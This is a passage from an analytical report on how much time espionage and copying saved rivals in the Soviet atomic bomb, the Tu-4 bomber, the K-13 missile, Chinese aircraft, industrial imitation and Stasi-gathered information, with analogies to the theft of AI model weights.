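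Other estimates come with less reasoning. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950, quotes Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. William Laurence of the New York Times, whom the committee's staff quoted, wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos put the time saved at a year or more. Laurence thought it was at least three years and possibly ten.

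Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said much later that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He stressed that Soviet scientists still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that all the spies together may have saved about two years. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet project, concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American bomb.

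Adding each estimate to August 1949 gives the date it assumes for a Soviet bomb without spying:

| Who | Whose spying | Time saved | Implied date without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos colleagues, quoted by Laurence | Fuchs | At least 1 year | August 1950 or later |
| Dean | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Joint Committee staff | Four people | At least 18 months | Early 1951 or later |
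| Laurence | Fuchs | 3 to 10 years | 1952 to 1959 |
| Flerov | All spies | 1 to 2 years at most | August 1951 at the latest |
| History Today | Fuchs | 6 months to 2 years | Early 1950 to August 1951 |
| Holloway | All spies | About 1½ to 3 years | 1951 or 1952 |

Some of the people who estimated the years saved had reasons to prefer a high or a low figure. In the 1990s, after former intelligence officers claimed that spying had produced the bomb, Soviet scientists published the secret record to get credit for their own work. According to History Today, they freely admitted that the intelligence had kept them off false trails, but said they still had to answer many questions themselves.

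Michael Perrin, an atomic energy official at the British Ministry of Supply, questioned Fuchs in January 1950, shortly before Fuchs was arrested. By Perrin's account, Fuchs was surprised that the Soviet test had come so soon, because he had not thought the Soviet Union could build the necessary plants in the time. If Fuchs was right that the plants were the main difficulty, a lack of diagrams like his could not have been what limited Soviet progress.

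A year into Fuchs's prison sentence, Time's *Problem in Security* reported that officials wondered whether his knowledge had reached Soviet physicists in a usable form. Documents that Russian intelligence released after 1991 showed that it had. As the Nuclear Weapon Archive explains, one of them contains very detailed design information for the bomb that the Soviets copied.

### When a Soviet bomb would have come anyway

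A bomb needs a working design and enough plutonium, so it can't be built until both are ready. Spying on the design saves time only if the plutonium would otherwise have been ready first.

The best evidence of how much time the stolen design saved is a bomb that the Soviets designed themselves. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, was already working on his own design when he received Fuchs's material, but he decided that copying the American bomb was safer. The Soviet design was smaller, lighter and about twice as powerful, and the team tested it in September 1951, about two years after the copy. If it would have taken as long without the copy, the stolen design saved about two years. The team might have finished sooner if it had not been working on the copy, but it also learned from building and testing the copy, so the true saving could be more or less than two years.

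The supply of uranium determined when the Soviet Union could make plutonium. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, one kind of reactor needed heavy water, which the Soviet Union lacked, and the kind that used graphite needed much more uranium than the Soviets could obtain. Uranium from defeated Germany helped to get the first reactors running, and Kurchatov reportedly told Khariton that a haul of about 100 tonnes had saved a year. By that account, a single seizure of uranium saved about as much time as all of Fuchs's spying did by the lower estimates.

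Historians who emphasise uranium tend to give spies less credit. The Soviets had enough plutonium for a bomb by about June 1949 and tested one in August, so the copied design was ready almost as soon as the material was. Getting the design a year earlier would barely have changed the test date. Reports on how the Americans built reactors and extracted plutonium may have sped up the test more than the bomb diagrams did, but they receive much less attention.

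American intelligence analysts also treated uranium as the limit, and they predicted the first Soviet bomb too late. Steury (2005) traces their forecasts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. Analysts repeated these dates five days before the first Soviet test. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they repeated the mid-1953 date three days before Truman announced that the Soviets had already exploded a bomb.

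| Forecast | Expected date | How early the test came |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, earliest possible | Mid-1950 | About 10 months |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | About 16 months |
| CIA, most probable | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years |

Until at least July 1950, the CIA did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project, so it was in effect forecasting a Soviet bomb without theft. The difference between the forecast and the test therefore reflects both the effect of spying and every other mistake the analysts made.

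The analysts' largest error was about uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the ore that was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 to 2 per cent. Analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. They also discounted evidence from Bitterfeld in East Germany, where a chemical plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year in total.

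Using the CIA's most probable date as the baseline would suggest that spying saved nearly four years, though most of that would be the analysts' error. The British forecast happens to give a figure close to the usual estimates, but it rested on the same assumption about uranium. Forecasts of how long a Chinese developer would need to match an American model could go wrong in a similar way, for example by missing a source of chips.

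### Why the design was not enough

Even with Fuchs's diagram, the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi explained this in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. A thief can copy a document in minutes, but whoever receives it has to develop the missing skill again, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier the second time.

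Much of the work at Los Alamos was of this kind. An early plan for the laboratory called for 12 experimental physicists and six theorists, with assistants and secretaries, because the physics of a bomb already seemed clear. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, make crucibles that molten metal would not corrode, and set off a shell of explosive at every point at almost the same instant.

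Khariton asked for 70 people, and an official wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up with many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his team had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. The scientists had little experience of production, so the programme brought in a senior mechanical engineer in 1948. Another engineer took charge of the electrical system that set off the explosives.

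Britain is an even better test because it had both the design and some of the people. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and he had kept some papers. The British still needed five years. Their explosive lenses shrank unevenly in the moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the core twice, partly because they worried about flying with a complete bomb on board, so the result was not really a copy.

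MacKenzie and Spinardi set out the dates for the programmes they considered well documented:

| Country | Start of development | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No |

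The copiers were quicker than China but not clearly quicker than France, which is not known to have had a stolen design. The comparison is rough because the countries gave the work very different levels of priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that the dates are not enough to tell how much time went into designing a bomb and how much into making its plutonium or uranium. They also interviewed American weapons designers, some of whom opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a reason to stress how much their judgment mattered. The historical cases don't depend on those interviews.

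Later programmes could buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent, such as fast computers and vacuum furnaces, which replaces some of the skill needed to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this helped only up to a point. Iraq had bought a great deal of such equipment by the 1991 Gulf War but still had not solved its design problems.

### Pakistan's centrifuges and China's warheads

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs, knowing which companies supplied the parts. Pakistan first enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 1978. By most accounts it did not make weapons-grade uranium until the early or mid-1980s, six to ten years after Khan brought the designs home.

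Pakistan also reportedly received a complete, already tested bomb design from China, but its engineers still took several years to master implosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official's remark that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

A weak follower can gain more from a theft than a strong one, even if it takes much longer to absorb what it stole. Pakistan had few engineers with any experience of centrifuges, and developing its own might have taken 15 or 20 years, or might never have succeeded. If it would have taken 15 years, and absorbing the stolen designs took eight, the theft saved seven years, far more than most people credit to Fuchs. Nobody has established how long Pakistan would have needed without the designs, though.

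The Chinese case concerns a more advanced design. In May 1999 a US House select committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen information on every kind of thermonuclear warhead that the United States then deployed on its ballistic missiles, including the W88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The committee claimed that China had made advances in a handful of years that had taken the United States decades.

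American intelligence agencies had published a more cautious assessment the month before, after a panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it. They judged that espionage had probably accelerated China's work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising approaches. They believed China had at least basic design information on the W88, but they did not know whether it had any blueprints. They thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and they had seen no resulting change in its deployed warheads.

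Unlike the 1951 committee, neither assessment estimated how many years spying saved. That would have required knowing how quickly Chinese designers, who had been testing hydrogen bombs since 1967, would have developed a compact warhead on their own. Some of the evidence was also suspect, because an important document about the W88 came from a Chinese walk-in source who the CIA later judged was controlled by Chinese intelligence. The case supports the claim that stolen information saved China some time but gives no basis for estimating how much.

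### From a bomb design to copied weights

The Soviet lag did not grow again after 1949. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1953, though it did not test a weapon of the more powerful American type until 1955. Spying explains little of this, because the hydrogen bomb design that Fuchs knew did not work, and American scientists found a different one after he had left. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, wrote that a Soviet programme based on what Fuchs knew "must have led to the same failure" as the American one (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Fuchs also passed on a later idea of his own in 1948, but it seems to have had no effect on the Soviet programme (Bernstein, 2010).

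Stolen notes about AI research could mislead a thief in the same way, because a developer's plans for its next model include ideas that will fail. Model weights carry less of this risk because they result from choices that worked, and a thief can check them by running the model. Soviet scientists could fully check Fuchs's design only by building it.

The nuclear timescale does not apply directly to weights, mainly because weights are a finished product, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still faces nearly all the difficulty of building the bomb. The closer comparison is with a captured aircraft or missile, which the new owner can examine and sometimes use at once.

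The Soviet Union took about four years from the start of its full-scale effort. If it would have needed five or six without spies, spying saved between a fifth and a third of the time. A thief that took only an AI developer's methods and saved the same share of a 6.5-month catch-up time would gain one to two months. A thief that took the weights and had suitable chips would save 3.5 to 5.5 months, based on absorption times inferred from open-weight models. Spying could easily save a different share of the time in AI, where experiments take days and don't require building a plutonium plant.

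Tacit knowledge matters much more for building the next model than for running the stolen one, because the weights do not include the engineers' experience. A country with strong AI developers already has much of that experience, as the Soviet Union already had good physicists. Pakistan's slow progress with Khan's designs is a better guide to how a country without such developers would fare with a stolen model.

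Chips are the AI counterpart of the scarce materials in nuclear weapons. In 1949 the United States had around 170 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had one. The Soviets had ended the American monopoly but could not yet match the arsenal. A thief with one working copy of a model and few chips would be in a similar position. The thief could reuse its chips, though, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium, which takes a reactor months to make.

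The Soviets also gained the certainty that a bomb could work, which Steury considers an incalculable advantage. Everyone had that certainty after Hiroshima. Even without spying, Chinese developers learn what is possible whenever an American company launches a model, so the measured gap already includes that benefit. A thief would gain it only if the stolen model had capabilities that its developer had kept secret.

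## Aircraft and missiles: what copying a finished machine saved

Someone who captures an aircraft or missile has a finished product, as a thief of model weights does, but has to manufacture every additional copy. The Soviet Union took about two years to copy a small American missile and four to five to copy a large bomber. China, working from stolen files instead of captured machines, took longer.

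### The B-29 and the Tu-4

In 1944, the United States began bombing Japan with the B-29, its newest heavy bomber, which it twice refused to supply to the Soviet Union. Several B-29s made emergency landings on Soviet territory that year, and the Soviet Union, then neutral in the war against Japan, kept them. Crews flew three of them to Moscow, where Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart, used another for test flights and training, and kept the third as a reference.

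Stalin told Tupolev to stop work on his own comparable bomber and copy the B-29 as quickly as possible. About 900 factories and research institutes took part, and they finished the design work, including 105,000 drawings, within a year. Soviet aluminium came in metric thicknesses that did not match the American sheets, so engineers had to recalculate the structure and bring new alloys into production. The copy, the Tu-4, was less than 1 per cent heavier than the original. It first flew in May 1947, two and a half to three years after the B-29s landed in the Soviet Union, and entered large-scale service in 1949.

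As with the atomic bomb, the Soviet copy of the B-29 took at least as long as the original. The US Army asked manufacturers for designs in early 1940, and the B-29 first flew in September 1942 and went into combat in 1944. Copying gave the Soviet Union a proven design, which a country with little recent experience of heavy bombers might have taken much longer to develop itself. Nobody knows when Tupolev's own bomber would have been ready, so the time saved can't be calculated.

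The Soviets fitted their copy of the B-29 with an engine they already had under development instead of copying the original's. It descended from an American engine that they had built under licence in the 1930s. The copying would presumably have taken longer without that engine.

By 1949 the US Air Force had the much larger B-36 in service and was testing the jet-powered B-47, so the Tu-4 was already out of date. The Soviet lag then shrank over the next two generations:

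| American bomber | In service | Rough Soviet counterpart | In service | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 | 1944 | Tu-4 | 1949 | 5 years |
| B-47 | 1951 | Tu-16 | 1954 | 3 years |
| B-52 | 1955 | Tu-95 | 1956 | 1 year |

In the growth models, the lead recovers after a single theft. In this case it kept shrinking, probably in part because of the experience the Soviet Union gained from building 847 Tu-4s. But the Soviet Union was also spending heavily on bombers and might have closed much of the gap anyway.

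### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder, an American missile that steers towards the heat of an enemy aircraft, entered service in 1956. In September 1958, during fighting near Taiwan, one hit a Chinese MiG-17 and lodged in it without exploding. The pilot landed, and the Chinese removed the missile. The Soviet Union heard about this and persuaded China to hand the missile over.

The United States had spent most of a decade developing the Sidewinder. The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, and an improved version followed in 1962. The copy was so close that American engineers could swap parts between a captured K-13 and a Sidewinder, and both missiles still worked. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of the Soviet team, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". By the late 1960s his colleagues were designing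 a new version roughly equal to one of the improved American Sidewinders.

The historian Ron Westrum claims that the Soviets also got the plans from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for them, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the missile from China. If Westrum is right, the two years are how long copying took with both the missile and its plans, and copying from the missile alone would probably have taken longer.

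China had the missile before the Soviet Union did but was much slower to produce its own. It received the K-13's technology from the Soviet Union in 1962, as part of a deal for fighter aircraft, and finished testing a Chinese-made version in 1967. Political upheaval in China and the break with the Soviet Union make the comparison imperfect, but China took about five years, with official help, to do what the Soviets had done in two. The copier's ability made more difference than anything the original's designers could have done to make copying harder.

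### The Soviet Union's own figures

The most specific official estimates of time saved come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Soviet Military Industrial Commission collected requests from weapons designers and passed them to the intelligence services and other collectors. Each year it reported what the collectors had delivered and how much money this had saved. The United States obtained and published some of these figures.

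| What the Soviets acquired | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Documents on the F-18 fighter | About 5 years, by the Soviets' estimate |
| Radar secrets sold by William Bell, an American radar specialist, in 1978–81 | About 5 years |
| Documents used for a new generation of fuzes | 2 years of research |
| Western technology for projects at an advanced stage | Up to 2 years |
| Western technology for projects at an early stage | Up to 5 years |

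The F-18 documents helped Soviet engineers design radars for finding and attacking aircraft at lower altitudes, which are hard to detect because the ground also reflects radar waves. The Soviets valued the research they had avoided at the equivalent of $55 million, and the Defense Department thought this probably represented over a thousand person-years of work.

The Soviets used the savings to make weapons more sophisticated and to start additional projects, so their fighters did not necessarily arrive five years earlier. The Defense Department found that the basic time they needed to field advanced weapons "remains about the same". According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), stolen technology shortened or eliminated a research stage in only 27 per cent of the roughly 5,000 projects that benefited each year. Most of the others gained better technology but no time. A thief of AI models might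 likewise spend the months it saved on a more ambitious successor, in which case the change in release dates would understate the time gained from the theft.

The commission's figures also do not show an enormous profit. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion roubles a year, or some 2.5 billion over five years, to buy Western hardware and documents. It counted 1.4 billion roubles of savings in research costs between 1976 and 1980. It probably spent much less than it set aside, because it met only about a third of its requests each year.

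Several of the people behind these estimates had reasons to inflate them. The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look important, but it still considered the totals conservative because they probably left out capital costs. The Pentagon would not tell reporters how it got the Soviet figures. A likely source is Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who passed documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* describes his papers and gives the same figure for annual Soviet spending, $1.4 billion.

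American officials who wanted tighter export controls had a motive to give high estimates of the Soviet gain. *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* (Grier, 1985) reports that a group led by Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, had been complaining for years about the loss of Western technology. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told reporters that the Soviets were advancing their military programmes "by several years". This is hard to reconcile with his own department's finding that the time needed to field weapons had hardly changed.

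### Tolkachev's radar secrets

The United States made a similar claim about a spy of its own. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow bureau that designed radars for Soviet fighters, photographed thousands of pages of secret documents for the CIA before his arrest in 1985. The US Air Force reportedly valued his material at about $2 billion in research costs, and according to CIA records it saved up to five years of research and development.

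The CIA was judging its own operation, and successes like this helped it justify its budget and the risks it took in Moscow. The Air Force had less reason to exaggerate the CIA's success, but its figure was still an estimate of what it would have spent without the documents.

The saving also differed in kind from the Soviet one, because the Americans were ahead in radar and had no wish to copy Soviet designs. They learned what the Soviet radars could and could not detect, which let them build equipment to defeat those radars and cancel work that would not have helped. A state could similarly study a rival's stolen weights for weaknesses, such as inputs that reliably mislead the model, and would need only a few chips to do so. This would be useful even to a state that was already ahead.

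### Su Bin and the stolen aircraft files

Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, helped hackers in China steal files from American defence companies. According to ExecutiveGov, the conspiracy ran from October 2008 to March 2014, and its members meant to sell the data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems* adds that Chinese military officers took part in the hacking. Su pleaded guilty in 2016 and received a 46-month prison sentence.

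The hackers first targeted Boeing in 2009, according to the criminal complaint described by Courthouse News. They took 630,000 files, totalling 65 gigabytes, on the C-17, a large military transport aircraft. They also sought data on the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. A 2-terabyte file of model weights would be about 30 times the size of the stolen C-17 files.

China's own large transport, the Y-20, resembles the C-17. It first flew in January 2013 and entered service in 2016, 21 years after the C-17 did. Chinese designers had started work on it before the hackers first targeted Boeing, so the stolen files could have helped with details but not with the decision to build it. The early Y-20s flew with Russian-designed engines. By 2016 Boeing had stopped making the C-17 and the United States had no newer aircraft of the type, so it was not extending its lead with a newer design.

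The fighter case is similar. China's J-31 first flew in October 2012, nearly six years after the F-35, but it was a prototype. China did not show its air force version, the J-35A, to the public until 2024, while the US Marine Corps had declared its F-35s ready for combat in 2015. The lag between usable aircraft was therefore closer to ten years than six.

There is no reliable official estimate of how much time these files saved. Su and his partners had an interest in telling buyers that the data was valuable. American prosecutors emphasised the seriousness of the theft, but a theft can be serious without helping Chinese engineers much.

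| Copy | What the copier had | When it got it | First flight | In service | Leader's position by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | Three complete B-29s | 1944 | 1947 | 1949 | B-36 in service, B-47 jet in testing |
| K-13 | One Sidewinder, possibly plans | 1958 | Not known | 1960 | Better Sidewinders in development |
| Y-20 | C-17 files | From 2009 | 2013 | 2016 | C-17 out of production, no successor |
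| J-31 and J-35 | F-35 files | Between 2008 and 2014 | 2012 | About 2025 | F-35 in service for about ten years |

The last two rows measure something different from the first two because the Chinese engineers were designing their own aircraft with some stolen data. Nobody has shown how much of the data they used.

### The argument that complexity slows copying

The political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying advanced weapons used to be fairly easy and has become very hard. They say a copier gains time only if the leader's know-how spreads easily and the copier has enough laboratories, factories and skilled people of its own to use what it takes, which economists call absorptive capacity. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

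A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Tolerances have also become so tight that three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's protection from radar.

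Blueprints are not enough under these conditions, partly because much of the knowledge is tacit. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring in the US Navy how the Americans made their quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine later illegally sold it machines that were. Similarly, a thief of model weights might lack chips, and smuggling could relieve that bottleneck.

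In one of two cases Gilli and Gilli compare, Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, making all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, partly by drawing on its steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

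The second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, which the United States put into service in 2005. China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It could draw on much more foreign technology than Germany could, it carried out extensive cyber espionage, and its military budget grew about tenfold between 1991 and 2017. Yet Gilli and Gilli found that after twenty years its stealth fighter was still inferior to the American one. That fighter, the J-20, first flew in 2011 and entered service in 2017, and the early aircraft used Russian engines. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) also argues that blueprints for some core technologies would hardly be enough for a rival to build an equally advanced aircraft.

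The two periods start from different points, however. Germany's three to five years run from the Dreadnought's appearance, while China's twenty run from the start of its own programme, several years before the F-22 entered service in 2005. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. That is still at least twice as long as Germany needed, and the J-20 was not the F-22's equal.

Robert Farley, an academic who writes about military technology, wrote in The Diplomat (2019) that if the article's argument is right, the advantage of moving first may be growing. He also doubted that a battleship and a stealth fighter can be compared. The Gillis replied to this in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). In the second part of their reply, they answered his point that China trails the United States in stealth aircraft but leads every other country.

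Farley's second point matters most for estimating the time a theft saves. China began with old Soviet designs and overtook richer and more experienced aircraft makers, though not the United States. Stolen data may have helped it do so. One published summary of Gilli and Gilli concludes that imitation "no longer saves time or money", but the evidence does not establish this. Their article does not estimate when China would have had a stealth fighter without espionage, and a country can be twelve years behind the leader even if copying saved it five years.

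Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars the Gillis had criticised, replied with Shahryar Pasandideh in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019). Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on the commercial sector. The Gillis answer this kind of claim by arguing that modern fighters have little in common with commercial products. Model weights are much closer to Horowitz's description, because a stolen model would run on the same chips as commercial AI services.

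### Whether the argument applies to model weights

Gilli and Gilli cite scholars who think software is easier to copy than hardware because it doesn't require a large industrial base, but reply that a fighter's software has to work perfectly with the rest of the aircraft. Someone who stole all 5.6 million lines of the F-35's code would have no aircraft to run it on.

A thief with model weights would need only suitable chips to run the model. Nearly all the time the Soviets spent on the Tu-4 went into drawings, alloys and factories, and a copied file needs none of these. The copy is also identical to the original, so copying introduces no equivalent of a manufacturing defect. Most of the complexity of a frontier model lies in training it, which the thief skips.

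Integration still causes some delay, but Huawei's engineers adapted DeepSeek's R1 to their chips in weeks to months, while integrating a fighter takes years.

The complexity argument is much more convincing for the thief's next model, because training it would pose problems similar to those Chinese aircraft designers faced.

Soviet computers are perhaps the best historical test of copying software. The Soviet Union and its allies built a series of computers, known as Ryad, that copied the design of the IBM 370. One reason was that compatible machines could run IBM's software, which American programmers had spent years writing. The software did not have to be manufactured, and owners could use it almost as soon as their machines worked.

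The Soviets were still short of good hardware. They copied American chips too, including an Intel microprocessor whose part number they kept almost unchanged. In 1985 the Defense Department predicted that copying chips would become harder, because a copier would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing steps. It expected the gap in microelectronics to widen. This was an early version of the Gillis' argument, applied to the machines that ran the software.

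Copying IBM also tied the Soviet bloc to IBM's choices. The Defense Department described a country that had been "compelled to follow Western direction in technological change" and would depend on the West for new ideas for at least another decade. A thief that built its software and chips around a stolen model would be tied to the leader's choices in the same way. If the thefts stopped, it would still have a good copy of the leader's design, but it would have had less practice designing its own models.

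## Statistical studies of imitation and industrial espionage

Historians write about the atomic bomb and the Tu-4 because those copies were dramatic, so these cases may not show how much copying usually saves. Economists have tried to measure this with data on dozens of products or thousands of stolen documents. Most of their data come from ordinary industries of the 1970s and 1980s, when nobody sold anything like a trained model.

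### What imitation costs and how long it takes

The standard figures come from Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), *Imitation Costs and Patents*, which compares the time and cost of developing 48 new products with the time and cost for a rival to copy them legally. The products came from American firms that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Time was counted from the start of applied research to the day the product went on sale, and cost included building a factory and launching the product. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the figures for the other 14 are the innovators' own estimates.

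On average, the imitators took 70 per cent as long as the innovator and spent 65 per cent as much. Mansfield explained in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the results varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more than all of it. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal.

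The famous copies can be put on the same scale, using the dates from their histories:

| Copy | Copier's time | Original developer's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-13 missile | 2 years | Most of a decade | About 0.25 |
| Average of the 48 products | – | – | 0.70 |
| Tu-4 bomber, to first flight | 2½ to 3 years | About 2½ years | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 4 years | 3 years | 1.3 |
| CXMT's memory chips, by prosecutors' dates | 7 years | 5 years | 1.4 |

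Three of the four famous copies have ratios of 1 or more, perhaps because these products were harder to make than most in the sample. The average may also make copying look easier than it is, because it would leave out firms that tried to imitate a product and gave up.

None of these ratios gives the time saved, which depends on how long the copier would have needed without copying.

If a leading AI developer spent a year on a model, from the first experiments to the launch, a legal imitator would need a little over eight months at the average ratio of imitation time to development time. A thief with suitable chips that served the model within one to three months would have a ratio of 0.25 or less, among the fastest in the sample. The average describes a fast follower better than a thief, because the imitators in the sample had to do their own development and build their own factories.

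### How quickly secrets leak anyway

Stealing a secret saves only the time until it would have leaked anyway. Mansfield estimated that time in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), using data from 100 American firms. Rivals knew of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months on average, and they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

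Together with the imitation ratio, these figures suggest how short a lead could be. Suppose a firm launches a product 36 months after deciding to develop it. A rival that hears of the decision after 12 to 18 months, starts at once and needs 70 per cent of the time, or about 25 months, would launch one to seven months after the innovator. This example favours the rival, because it could not take the finished product apart until the innovator launched it.

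Patents did not slow rivals much. Imitators copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years. For about half of the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how ideas spread and finds longer delays. It puts the most common delay between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These estimates are compatible with the shorter ones because a firm can know about an idea long before it publishes work that builds on it.

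In AI, methods leak faster than this, as the quick imitations of OpenAI's first reasoning model showed, so stealing a method may save a rival only a few months. Weights do not leak gradually, because staff who change jobs can remember ideas but not trillions of numbers. Unless the developer publishes them, a rival can get the weights only by theft.

### What the Stasi's informants brought home

Economists rarely get to see what spies have stolen. East Germany is an exception because a database kept by the Stasi, its security ministry, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much spying helped East German industry.

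According to a 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's study, the Stasi logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants in the West between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344. Stasi staff recorded the date, source and subject of each item and passed it to state firms that might use it. Firms could also order information, and the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi branch office on its premises.

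Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. They then compared the flow of information with each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, their equation is

> change in the West–East gap over the next 3 years = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + other influences

where the stolen items are those that arrived in the previous three years, output is in millions of euros, and ρ is the effect of spying. The other influences include patent applications in both countries, the size of the gap at the start, and anything that affected one industry throughout or every industry in one year. A negative ρ means that spying narrowed the gap. They estimated it at −0.049. The flow of information typically varied by about 1.4 items per million euros, so an industry with that much more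 information narrowed its gap by about 7 percentage points.

A correlation like this could be biased in either direction. Fast-moving Western industries have more secrets to steal, which would make spying look less useful than it was. The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that its leaders expected to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful.

To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had not planned. They first used only the information they would have expected from informants already in place in 1970, before later priorities could affect recruitment. They then used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, for example because they retired or lost their jobs. Compared with the original estimate, the effect was about a third larger with the first method and about two and a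 half times as large with the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, so they kept the smaller estimate.

They also tested whether the stolen information appeared to help 18 other developed countries that never received it, and found no significant effect on those countries' productivity gaps with West Germany. Spying did not measurably slow West German industry either, so East Germany's gap narrowed because its own productivity rose.

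The published version concludes that, without spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Some summaries wrongly describe this as a 13 per cent larger gap. By the 2017 figures, East German industry was about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry in 1989, so a ratio 13.3 per cent lower would have been about 30 per cent.

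The productivity gain can be converted into time, though only roughly. East German industries raised their productivity by an average of 4.6 per cent every three years. At that pace, the published estimate implies that two decades of steady spying put East German industry about nine years ahead of where it would have been. The smaller effect in the 2017 version implies about four years. The gain was large, but West German industry was still nearly three times as productive.

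### What spying did to East German research

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 estimates, an additional 1.4 stolen items per million euros of output was associated with a drop in patent applications of about half the East German average. The estimate is imprecise, and patents are a proxy for research, used because no consistent figures on research spending exist.

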